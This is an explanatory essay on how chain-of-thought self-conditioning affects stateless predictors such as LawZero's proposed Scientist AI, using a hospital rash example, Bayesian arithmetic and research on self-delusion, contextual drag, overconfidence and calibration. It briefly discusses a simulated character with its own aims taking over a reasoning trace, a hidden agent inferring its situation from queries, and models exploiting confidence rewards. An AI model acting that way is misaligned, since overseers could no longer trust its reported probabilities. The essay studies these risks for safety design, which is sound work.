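# Chain-of-thought reasoning and self-conditioning in predictors that answer each query once

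## A predictor that answers each question once

Chain-of-thought reasoning is text that a language model writes as it works toward an answer. The model samples this text one piece at a time and adds each piece to its own input, which affects what it writes next. This feedback is called self-conditioning, and today's conversational AI systems depend on it. Some proposals for safer AI try to avoid it by using a predictor that takes a question, returns a probability computed from what it has learned, and stops. A prominent example is the Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero.

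A hospital might ask either kind of system whether an antibiotic caused a patient's rash. The patient started the drug on Monday and had a rash by Friday. Her doctor stopped the drug, and the rash faded within three days. The predictor receives the case notes and the statement "the antibiotic caused the rash", runs its network once, and returns 0.62. The language model receives the same notes and writes six sentences. In the first three, it writes that the timing fits a drug reaction, that antibiotics of this class often cause rashes, and that the patient improved after the doctor stopped the drug. In the fourth, it mentions a virus as another possible cause, and in the fifth, it dismisses the virus because the notes mention no fever. In the sixth, it concludes that the drug very probably caused the rash, at about 90 percent.

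The two figures could differ for many reasons, and nothing so far shows which is better. Both depend on the notes and on what the network learned in training, but the 90 percent also depends on the five sentences that the model happened to write first. If the opening sentence had been about viruses, the rest might have been different.

### Sampling, and reasoning by sampling

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One run of its network takes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary software around the network then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This procedure is autoregressive sampling. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the probability of the whole continuation is

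$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Every factor after the first is conditioned on the model's own earlier draws as well as the prompt. Suppose the model in the hospital gives a 70 percent chance to an opening about timing and a 10 percent chance to an opening about viruses. If the opening about viruses is drawn, the next run continues from it and treats it as fixed input, just like the doctor's notes. Nothing in the text shows that this opening had only a 10 percent chance.

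Chain of thought uses this mechanism. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt contained examples with the intermediate steps written out. One explanation is that a single run of the network performs a fixed amount of computation, and a written step stores a partial result that the next run can use. Since late 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The training software usually samples many traces for the same problem, checks the final answers, and adjusts the network to make traces that ended in a correct answer more probable. The resulting reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they reply. The method depends on self-conditioning, because a trace can only improve an answer by influencing it.

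### The number the predictor aims at

Nobody observes an antibiotic causing a rash. The notes record a dose, a date of onset and a recovery, and the causal claim is a latent statement, one whose truth a reasoner has to estimate from what it did observe. Probability theory prescribes how. Before reading this patient's notes, a reasoner holds some probability that a rash in a patient on this drug comes from the drug. This is the prior; let it be 0.20. Let the course that the notes describe, with onset in the first week and recovery after the last dose, have probability 0.65 if the drug is to blame and 0.10 if something else is. (All these figures are invented.) Bayes' rule then gives

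$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.65}{0.20 \times 0.65 + 0.80 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.13}{0.21} \approx 0.62.$$

The result is the posterior, the probability the reasoner should hold after updating its prior on the data. The reasoner still assigns the remaining 0.38 to viruses and every other cause, but the language model dropped the virus in the fifth of its six sentences.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out the Scientist AI, applies the same rule to whole theories of how the world works. A theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives the observed data. This prior falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so ten extra bits divide the prior by 1,024. To answer a question, an ideal reasoner takes the weighted average of all the theories' answers. The average is meant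 to make the system cautious. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system that averages them reports a substantial risk, whereas one that settles on a single theory may report none.

No one can compute the average exactly for questions of any interest. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is easy to say how probable wet grass is after rain, but working out how probable rain is when the grass is wet means considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else the question left unmentioned, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Amortized inference avoids this by training a network to output the result of the calculation directly. Almost all the computation then happens during training, and a later query can take as little as one run of the network. Much of the training data can come from simulation, because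 a model of the world can generate as many cases of rain and sprinklers as the available compute allows.

The result is an approximation, and its quality has to be tested empirically. The 2025 paper acknowledged that researchers had so far tried such methods on theories only in narrow domains, where the descriptions were short enough for a network far smaller than those of the leading AI systems.

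### The Scientist AI in outline

The fullest formal account of the design comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It starts with a rewriting of the training data that they call contextualization. For example, a web page on which the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward enters the dataset as a record that the society said so in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent statement, whose truth the system judges against everything else it has. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter as plain facts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but leave the algorithm for later work.

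LawZero wants to train the Predictor on these data. The Predictor is a network that takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a number $Q(y \mid x)$. The training objective reaches zero only when that number equals the posterior on every query. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities as it reads such a sentence, but they measure how likely each word is to follow the words before it, so a falsehood that people often repeat gets a high probability.

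Finally, training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. His forecast is accurate because he caused the loss. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks about them, but no part of its training may favor one version of the network over another because of those effects.

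So far, all of this is a design and the arguments for it. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the work as under way, with much left to do. The formal paper has the Predictor start from scratch rather than from an existing language model, though it allows for a fine-tuned language model as a test of the idea. For now, evidence about how reasoning traces behave therefore has to come from other kinds of systems, and applying it to the Predictor requires an argument that it carries over.

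### What statelessness rules out

The formal paper defines a Predictor as a stateless function that assigns a number strictly between 0 and 1 to each query $(x, y)$ from a fixed family of queries of bounded length. A footnote explains that "stateless" means the output depends only on the current query, not on any internal record of earlier queries in deployment, and that the Predictor "maintains no writable memory that persists across query evaluations". If the hospital asks about a second patient, nothing from the first case carries over unless someone puts it into the context.

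In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the same property less formally. Each call gets a fresh instance, and two identical calls return identical results. They argue that an agent has a persistent internal state that holds its goals and its picture of its own situation, so it is harder for a system that can't store this state to be an agent. They add that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query removes this protection and makes it an agent. Because a hidden agent might also work out its situation from clues in the query, they recommend leaving out any mention of the AI where possible.

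None of this restricts what happens within a single query. A language model that starts each conversation with an empty context and always picks the most probable token has no memory of earlier questions and always gives the same answer to the same question. It therefore computes a function of its input, as the definition requires. It may still write two thousand tokens of reasoning, each conditioned on the previous ones, before it outputs 0.62. If only the number is returned, the system looks from outside exactly like the predictor that ran its network once.

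The network inside a language model is stateless in the footnote's sense, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the text it receives. (Practical systems store intermediate results between runs, but only to avoid recomputing them.) The loop is a series of stateless calls, each of which adds to the text that the next one receives. Whether a system conditions on itself therefore depends on what counts as one query. If a query is a single run, feeding its output into the next run is exactly the recurrence that the 2025 paper warns against, but if a query is the whole trace, the definition doesn't cover this feedback.

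The formal paper draws the wider boundary, at least in its notation. It uses $Q(y \mid x)$ for the full prediction, whether that comes straight from the network or from an average over intermediate statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. The Explainer's statements are not meant to work like an ordinary chain of thought, but the definition of statelessness alone would not distinguish them from one.

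### Why the loop matters to the designers

The people who write text are agents with aims, and a system that learns to continue their text also learns to continue pursuing those aims. Fornasiere and colleagues regard a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text as not goal-directed in itself. They add in a footnote that it often behaves like an agent by imitation when someone samples from it, especially in a context that sets a goal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the formal paper, lists both imitation and training for outcomes as ways capable systems can quietly become goal-directed.

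Sampling lets the imitation grow. A few sentences of a trace may happen to read like a particular sort of writer, such as a consultant determined to defend the hospital. Those sentences are then in the input, so the most plausible continuation is more from the same consultant. A character takeover occurs when a simulated speaker with its own aims comes to govern what the model writes next. A lone 0.62 carries little risk of this, because it is too short to establish a speaker and no later output of the system has to be consistent with it.

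Even advocates of single-pass answers doubt that they are good enough. The formal paper compares a single run of the network to quick intuition and describes it as "potentially incoherent" and likely to be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability across different queries. For example, a predictor that gives a probability of 0.62 that the drug caused the rash must give 0.38 that it did not. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out a less visible error, which is that a predictor's answers can depend on how someone breaks a question into parts. Both Scientist AI papers propose spending more computation on explanations, arguments or proofs when a query arrives. The formal paper gives the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch may justify far more confidence than the network's first estimate.

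The designers thus have reasons both to want the intermediate text and to worry about it. Is reasoning before answering enough to restore the loop in a predictor that keeps nothing between queries and that no one rewards for the effects of its answers?

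## The argument that reasoning step by step brings the loop back

The argument that reasoning does restore the loop runs as follows.

1. When a system conditions on its own samples, an accidental start can entrench itself.
2. A system that reasons step by step samples its reasoning trace and conditions on it.
3. Statelessness across queries does not prevent this within a query.
4. So a system that answers each query once, but reasons first, has the loop again.

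In this argument, "conditions on" can mean several different operations, and only some of them entrench an accidental start. All three premises look true and the conclusion seems to follow, but the argument succeeds only if reasoning traces involve the operations that cause this entrenchment.

### Four things a sampled sentence can be

A system conditions on itself when it draws an output $z$ from its own distribution $Q(z \mid x)$, adds $z$ to its input, and computes its next output from $Q(\cdot \mid x, z)$, so a different draw could have changed what came next. This definition doesn't specify what $z$ counts as once it is in the input, and in the hospital it could be any of four things.

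The step could be a computed result, such as the model working out that four days passed between Monday and Friday. The notes already fix that number, so writing it down adds no information, since $P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x)$ when $z = f(x)$. A language model samples the word "four" like any other word, but a competent one gives it nearly all the probability. Writing the result down does harm only if the model gets the arithmetic wrong.

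A reasoning step could be a hypothesis, such as "suppose a virus caused the rash". The system works out its answer assuming this is true, then assuming it is false, and weights the two answers by how probable each assumption is, so the uncertainty about the virus stays in the calculation throughout.

It could be a presumed observation, as when the model writes "a virus did not cause the rash" although nobody tested for one. Suppose the 0.38 that the posterior leaves for other causes is 0.30 for a virus and 0.08 for everything else. A system that treats its own sentence like a laboratory report deletes the 0.30 and rescales the rest, which gives $0.62 / 0.70 \approx 0.89$ for the drug. That is close to the 90 percent in the six-sentence trace, but it depends on a claim that the system itself gave a probability of only 0.70. If the system had sampled the opposite claim, its figure for the drug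 would have been near zero.

Finally, the sentence could be a clue about who is speaking. "As this department has always maintained" contains no information about rashes, but people who write such things differ from people who don't in their jobs, aims and knowledge. A network trained only to predict text computes how probable the next words are given that someone wrote the earlier ones, so for such a network every sentence is at least a clue about its writer.

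### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works out what happens when a model that learned by watching an expert treats its own actions as if the expert had taken them. In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows the arrangement and always opens the box with the prize. The model learns to predict the expert but is never shown the arrangement.

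As long as the model only watches, it does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1,$$

and the model correctly predicts a prize.

When the model chooses, it samples a box from its own prediction of the expert's choice. Suppose it draws box 1. If the software feeds this choice back as another expert action, the same calculation again predicts a prize with certainty. It would do so after drawing box 2 as well. The true chance is ½, because the draw did not depend on where the prize was, but the calculation treats the choice as made by someone who knew.

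Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and they repair it with the do-operator, a device from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Writing $\text{do}(a)$ instead of $a$ means that something set the action from outside, without the causes that normally produce it. The expert's choice depends on where the prize is. The model's choice doesn't, because box 1 comes up with probability ½ under either arrangement:

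$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{do(open 1)}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

The choice cancels out. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, since the contents do depend on the arrangement.

The mistake can reinforce itself over several rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out with probability 0.75 and four that pay out with probability 0.25. Their expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model that imitates this expert happens to play machine 3 first and wins nothing. If it counts its own play as the expert's, the play multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six (0.6 against 0.1), while the loss divides them by three (0.75 against 0.25). The odds therefore double, and the probability that machine 3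 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If the model instead applies the do-operator to its play, only the loss counts as evidence, and the probability falls to 0.08.

The paper shows three runs of twenty rounds for each method, and machine 1 is the best machine. In one of the runs without the do-operator, the model played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. Another run without it also settled on a wrong machine. All three runs with the do-operator ended mostly on machine 1. Six runs are only an illustration, but they show exactly what the first premise describes.

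### Reasoning learned from people who knew the answer

Ortega and colleagues apply the analysis to language models, whose actions are words. The hidden variable is then whatever the human writers had and the model lacks, such as an intention or a mood. In a conversation, the model should condition on the user's words but treat its own as interventions.

A reasoning trace fits this analysis at least as well as a conversation does, because much written reasoning comes from people who already knew the answer. A textbook author has the solution before writing the first line of the proof. A doctor publishing a case report usually knows how the case ended.

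Suppose the doctors who wrote the case reports in the training data had seen a conclusive test. When the drug was to blame, 90 percent of their reports opened with the timing and 2 percent with viruses. When something else was to blame, 37 percent opened with the timing and 23 percent with viruses. For a new patient with a 0.62 posterior probability that the drug is to blame, these invented figures imply a 70 percent chance of opening with the timing and a 10 percent chance of opening with viruses, the same chances as before.

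If a doctor with the test result wrote the opening about timing, a reader should raise the probability that the drug caused the rash to

$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.90}{0.70} \approx 0.80.$$

If the model sampled that opening itself, no test supports it and the right figure is still 0.62, but a model that conditions on the opening as though a doctor had written it returns 0.80. It would have returned 0.12 if it had sampled the opening about viruses.

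The boxes example differs from the rash example because the model's choice of box affects what it finds, whereas a sentence in a trace doesn't affect what caused the rash. The model predicts a prize after choosing either box, so its forecasts stay too high however often it repeats the exercise. In the rash example, the answers average out to 0.62 over many traces, so the harm comes from relying on any single answer.

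The delusion also matters less when the input already reveals the hidden variable. If the notes included the test result, the opening would add no information, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the two to differ widely when the input is ambiguous, as latent statements often are. A hard mathematical problem may also be ambiguous in practice, because a network that can't compute the answer in one run has to treat it as unknown, even though the problem determines it.

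Training can remove the delusion if someone who knows the hidden variable takes part. In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the model acts, an expert says what he would have done in the same situation, and the model trains on the expert's answer. The model's own action stays in its history, but across many cases it carries no information about the hidden variable, so the network learns not to treat it as evidence. With a fixed archive of text, there is no expert to ask. Ortega and colleagues called that case an open problem and pointed out that more text of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

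*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) is more optimistic. It defines delusion as the statistical divergence between the choices of an actor who sees the hidden state and those of a model trained without it. Retraining on the correct distribution removes this divergence, so developers could have a model learn most of a task from an archive and then correct the delusion with a little retraining.

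Reinforcement learning on a model's own traces might have a similar effect. The model generated those traces without access to the answer, so its opening sentences predict the truth less well than a doctor's would. Training that scored the final probability for accuracy would push the network to give those sentences less weight. Rewarding correct final answers, as developers usually do, pushes less strongly in that direction, because a model can give the right answer and still assign it far too high a probability.

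### What each premise needs

The first premise, that an accidental start can entrench itself, is true when a system treats its own samples as observations or as clues about a knowledgeable writer. It is false when the samples are correctly computed results, or when they are hypotheses and the system keeps the weight it gave each one.

The second premise accurately describes reasoning models. *Position* (2025) describes the procedure the same way but objects to calling the intermediate tokens thoughts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the procedure to a person thinking out loud.

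The argument also requires the trace to influence the answer, which it can't do if the answer was fixed before the first word. The trace must also contain sentences that the network uses in one of the harmful ways, and an ordinary trace probably does. In the hospital example, a count of days, a possible virus and its dismissal all enter the next run as the same kind of token. Ortega and colleagues argue that a word the model received and the same word produced by the model should be treated as two different symbols. A sequence of three binary symbols has 8 possible histories, or 64 if each symbol can be either received or produced by the model. Chat software does mark which passages the model wrote, so a network could learn that distinction, but only the wording of a sentence in the trace shows whether it is a supposition or a finding.

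The third premise is true by definition, since statelessness in the formal paper concerns what the Predictor keeps between queries.

Step-by-step reasoning therefore brings the loop back in a system that answers each query once if the system treats uncertain steps as settled, or treats its own sentences as if someone who knew more had written them. The system could reason at length without the loop if it kept every uncertain step as a weighted hypothesis and drew no inference from having written it. Whether any real system does this is an empirical question.

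### Which samples should count as interventions

Bengio and colleagues use the do-operator at one point in the Scientist AI. Under Requirement 3.28 of the formal paper, the Predictor must treat each prediction the system releases as an intervention. Adding a released prediction to a query may change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones. If the system reports a probability of 0.62 to the hospital, the doctor may choose a different antibiotic next time, and the Predictor should be able to forecast that. But it should not treat the release as evidence about what caused last week's rash.

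The system also produces samples it never releases. The Explainer proposes latent statements, the Predictor samples whether each one is true, and the system averages the resulting answers. Requirement 3.28 does not cover these samples, and it isn't obvious that it should.

Treating the content of a statement as an intervention would be a mistake. Suppose the Explainer proposes "a skin test for this drug would come back positive" and the Predictor samples "true". If so, the drug is more likely to be the cause, and the hypothesis is useful only because of this connection. An intervention would cut the connection, because we learn nothing about the patient from a test that was forced to come back positive. The hypothesis should instead be handled by ordinary conditioning, weighted by how probable it is.

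The logic of the do-operator does apply to the Explainer's choice of which statement to propose, so the Predictor should not treat that choice as evidence. If it took the proposal as a sign that somebody had reason to suspect the drug, it would make the same mistake as the model with the boxes.

Contextualization lets the designers distinguish the two, because "the test is positive" and "someone wrote that the test is positive" are different statements with different probabilities. But it doesn't supply the weights. If the system drew one truth value, answered on that basis and stopped, it would be treating a hypothesis as an observation, even with the statement in the proper syntax.

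### Errors that persist

In this argument, the idea that a start entrenches itself can refer to three harms with different causes. The simplest is that an early error makes later errors more likely.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured self-conditioning with a running total. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number in a list in the prompt, and added the number to the total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model updated the total correctly on turn 100. They scored only the new step, so a wrong total inherited from earlier turns didn't count against the model. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an equally long history without errors.

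Reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models favor success in the task over a plausible continuation, or that removing old reasoning traces between turns may have let them approach each turn independently. They also found that deleting the earlier history helped models that didn't reason. A stateless predictor gets that protection automatically because it keeps no history between queries.

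This result counts against any simple claim that reasoning strengthens the loop, but it concerns answers from earlier turns, which the reasoning models didn't look back at. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested a case closer to a reasoning trace. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. On a set of hard competition problems from 2024, one wrong draft lowered the score of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52 to 18 percent, while GPT-5 fell only from 89 to 88. Most models still did worse when the prompt said that the draft was wrong.

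The researchers compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that attempts made with the wrong draft resembled it more closely than attempts made without it. A model can apparently reject a draft and still build on it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that abandoned branches inside a long trace might have the same effect, but they didn't test this.

In both experiments the researchers put the errors into the context themselves, a limit of the earlier evidence on self-conditioning that Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They studied agents that had entered a wrong value partway through a task. When they added the correct value as a note from the user, the model that took over got 66 percent of its next targets right, compared with 51 percent with an empty note. When they instead rewrote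 the record to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in place, the figure fell from 50 to 44 percent.

The model may have treated the record as proof that the step was done. The two edits also differed in other ways, including their position and whether they were true, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It does show that correct information isn't enough on its own, and it fits the view that a sentence's effect depends on what the system treats it as.

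### Overconfidence

A system can be overconfident without making an error. If the drug did cause the rash, 0.89 looks better than 0.62. The overconfidence shows only across many patients. The drug caused the rash in only 62 percent of patients who had the same notes and for whom the system wrote "a virus did not cause the rash" and returned 0.89, because that sentence added no information about the cause to the notes.

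Experiments suggest that real models become overconfident in a similar way. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models concentrated their probability on fewer options after answers, including wrong ones, appeared in their context. The researchers picked the wrong answers at random from the multiple-choice options, so even answers that a model would seldom have given could mislead it. But these answers were again inserted by hand, and a model's own reasoning might influence it either more or less strongly.

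Overconfidence may be the most serious of the everyday failures for a predictor meant to give accurate probabilities. A guardrail that blocks an action when the risk exceeds a threshold depends on the small probabilities that a reasoning trace tends to drop.

### Character takeover

Character takeover depends on clues about who is writing. Suppose 2 percent of the texts that could follow the hospital's notes come from the consultant who wants to defend the hospital, and that he is always ten times as likely as anyone else to write a certain kind of sentence. After one such sentence, the probability that he is the writer is 17 percent. After two it is 67 percent, and after three it is 95 percent, at which point the model is in effect writing as the consultant.

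The same arithmetic limits the consultant's influence. If the model's probabilities are exact and it samples from them faithfully, he ends up writing about 2 percent of long traces, which is his original share. Sampling concentrates his small influence on every answer into complete control of a few. In a system that answers millions of questions, a few percent is still a large number of answers.

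Takeover requires several conditions that persistent errors and overconfidence don't. The network must have learned to continue text by speakers with aims. It must use its own sentences as evidence about which speaker is producing them, and the trace must be long enough for one speaker to emerge. That speaker's aims must also affect the answer. Sinha and colleagues compare their models' decline to a drift toward a personality that makes errors, but such a personality could make errors without having a goal, and their experiment provides no evidence of one.

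Bengio and colleagues define the harms they are concerned about as those that require many coordinated misjudgments or very large ones. A character that emerges in one reasoning trace disappears when the query ends, so it could cause such harm only if similar queries kept bringing it back or if a single answer were enough.

In the Scientist AI, contextualization is meant to remove the first requirement, because the claims about the world that the Predictor samples and reads back are not supposed to have a speaker. If that works, no consultant can take over. The Predictor could still settle on a wrong hypothesis and report it with too much confidence, because that mistake doesn't require a speaker.

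## When conditioning on one's own sampled reasoning is harmless

Suppose the hospital's system reasons in a single step before it answers. Nobody has given the patient a skin test for the drug, but the system predicts what the result would be. From the notes $x$, it assigns probability 0.6 to a positive result ($z = A$) and 0.4 to a negative one ($z = B$). Let $y$ be the statement that the antibiotic caused the rash. The probability of $y$ is 0.9 given a positive result and 0.2 given a negative one. The system draws $z$ from $p(z \mid x)$, adds this sampled result to its input, and then draws a final answer, yes or no, from $p(y \mid x, z)$.

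This is self-conditioning, but it doesn't distort the answers. Over many runs, the system says yes with probability

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62 = p(y \mid x),$$

which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gave earlier. The equation is the law of total probability. Each product in the sum is the joint probability $p(y, z \mid x)$, and adding these up over every value of $z$ leaves the probability of $y$ alone. The same holds for a trace of a thousand steps. If the system draws each step given the steps before it, the product of their probabilities is the probability of the whole trace, and summing over all traces again leaves $p(y \mid x)$. Length alone does no harm.

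The Predictor, however, returns a probability instead of a yes or no. After sampling one chain of thought $z$, it has computed $p(y \mid x, z)$, which is either 0.9 or 0.2, and neither number is its posterior.

### What a single chain costs

Log loss measures the damage from such a report as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. With a report of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the drug caused the rash and 2.30 if it didn't. The drug is to blame in 62 percent of patients with these notes, whichever test result the system happens to draw. The average loss is therefore 0.94 for a report of 0.9 and 1.08 for a report of 0.2. Since the system reports 0.9 in six runs out of ten and 0.2 in the other four, its expected loss is about 1.00. If it reported 0.62 every time, its expected loss would be 0.66.

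A forecaster who answers 0.5 regardless of the question has a log loss of 0.69 nats. A system with exactly the right probabilities does worse than that forecaster if it reports after sampling a single chain of thought.

A report from a single chain has a standard deviation of 0.34, and averaging the reports from $k$ independent chains reduces this to $0.34/\sqrt{k}$.

| Chains averaged | Standard deviation of the report | Expected log loss |
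|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Exact weighted average | 0 | 0.66 |

Ten chains only just beat the forecaster who always says 0.5.

Jensen's inequality explains the gap. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upward, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The negative logarithm is convex, so

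$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\ln p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; -\ln \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] = -\ln p(y \mid x).$$

The same inequality holds for the probability that $y$ is false, so averaging first gives a lower loss whether $y$ is true or false. If the drug caused the rash, the average loss is 0.71 for single chains and the loss is 0.48 for the averaged report. If it didn't, the losses are 1.47 and 0.97.

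A real skin test would also move the system to 0.9 or 0.2, with the same frequencies, but the expected loss would fall to 0.40 because a real result depends on the patient's actual condition. The sampled result depends only on the notes and a random number generator. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) uses the sampled case as an idealized model of overconfidence. A model draws a first hypothesis, writes reasoning that rarely contradicts it, and then states its confidence based on everything it has written.

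### The martingale property

The reports average to 0.62, although each one is wrong. A sequence of probabilities has the martingale property if the expected next value always equals the present one. The probabilities of anyone who updates by Bayes' rule on real evidence also have this property. A doctor whose probability is 0.62 before she opens a test result knows that it will change to 0.9 or 0.2, but she can't expect it to rise on average, because then she should have raised it already.

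The property is useful because researchers can test it without knowing the right answers. They record a model's probabilities before and after it reasons about many questions, then check whether they could have predicted the changes from the information the model had before reasoning. If so, the model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

Passing the test shows less, because a predictor that moves from 0.62 to 0.9 or 0.2 passes whether the skin-test result is real or sampled. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies a second check to AI agents, comparing how far their probabilities move with how much uncertainty they lose. For a Bayesian reasoner, the two are equal on average. In the skin-test example, both come to 0.12 in squared terms, even though nobody did the skin test. These checks can detect incoherence, but not a coherent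 system that reports too early.

### Four conditions

The calculation that gave 0.62 depended on four conditions. The system's probabilities were coherent, so the weighted average of its answers matched its direct answer. It drew each test result in proportion to its posterior probability. It averaged over the chains before reporting anything. It treated the test result as a hypothesis and discarded it when the chain ended.

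If the probabilities are incoherent, averaging over chains converges on a number that differs from the direct answer. Suppose the system still answers 0.62 when asked directly but gives 0.4 instead of 0.2 after a negative test. The chains then average 0.70, and sampling more of them won't show which figure is right. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models in general, between the probability that a model gives an answer directly and the probability that it gives that answer after thinking, which is a sum over all possible traces. Ordinary training doesn't force the two to be equal.

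Averaging also fails if a hypothesis sampled in one chain stays in the context for later ones. Suppose the first chain samples a positive test result, and the system runs 99 more with that result still in the context. If they all treat it as true, every chain returns 0.9, and the average of the hundred is as unreliable as a single chain. A sampled action causes a different problem because it is a choice, not a hypothesis about the world. As in the example of the prize and the frog, averaging over many such choices doesn't correct the forecast.

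### How reinforcement learning tilts the chains

Reinforcement learning on final answers changes how often the system draws each hypothesis. Suppose developers reward the hospital's system with 1 for a correct yes or no and 0 for a wrong one. The system answers yes after a positive test and no after a negative one, since those are the more probable answers. Yes is correct for 62 percent of these patients. If $a$ is the probability that the system writes "positive", its expected reward is

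$$0.62\,a + 0.38\,(1 - a) = 0.38 + 0.24\,a.$$

This is largest when $a = 1$. Training therefore pushes $a$ from 0.6 toward 1, and accuracy rises from 52 to 62 percent. By the end, every chain contains a positive skin test and gives the answer 0.9. The average of a thousand chains is also 0.9, and because the answers don't vary, nobody can detect the problem from their spread.

Developers often add a penalty for diverging from the original model, which weakens this effect. With a standard Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original odds of writing "positive" by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of writing "positive" rises to 0.94 and the chains average 0.86. Only an extremely strong penalty would keep the average near 0.62.

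Findings from real models are consistent with this. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for expected reward can produce models that put most of their probability on single outputs. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models far too confident when they are wrong.

Developers can also reward accurate stated probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models reason, then give an answer and a confidence. From the usual reward for correctness they subtracted the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. This combined reward improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of correct answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

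In the skin-test example, this reward would correct the reported confidence but not the chains. A confidence of 0.62 has the best expected Brier score after either draw, so one chain would be enough. The predictor's chains could still be biased, and averaging the answers they lead to would still give the wrong result for any question on which its confidence hadn't been trained.

The repair may also be hard to carry out. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward is highest when a model is both accurate and calibrated, whereas Ma and colleagues argue that the gradients for the two goals conflict, and they train for each goal separately. Both can be right if the conflict affects how training proceeds but not which model would score highest. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed combinations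 let models exploit the confidence reward, which reduced accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

### Guessing and computing

So far the sampled step has been a guess about an unknown fact, such as the result of a skin test, which more writing about the notes can't settle. Other steps carry out computations. Suppose someone asks a network whether 391 is prime, and a single run gives a probability of 0.5. If the network then writes that 17 times 23 is 391, the probability should fall almost to zero. The network has received no new data, since the question already determined the answer. The uncertainty came from the limited computation in one run, and the multiplication removed it.

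The multiplication would have come out differently if 391 had been prime, whereas the sampled skin test result did not depend on the truth. Conditioning on the product therefore affects log loss in the same way as conditioning on a real skin test result. So it would be wrong to advise a predictor to ignore its own sampled steps in arithmetic, or to trust them in the skin test case.

Running the system again helps to tell guesses from computations. A guess should vary between runs as often as the system's uncertainty implies, while a correct computation gives the same result every time. But the test can fail, because a systematic arithmetic error also repeats, and so does a guess after reinforcement learning has pushed $a$ to 1.

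Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and six laboratory experiments. They put the prior and every relevant probability distribution into the prompt, so models only had to calculate the posterior. Five open models answered without reasoning, and their posteriors were far from the correct one after a few experiments. Their errors accumulated because they also chose which experiments to run, and they ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and the best, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal agent throughout.

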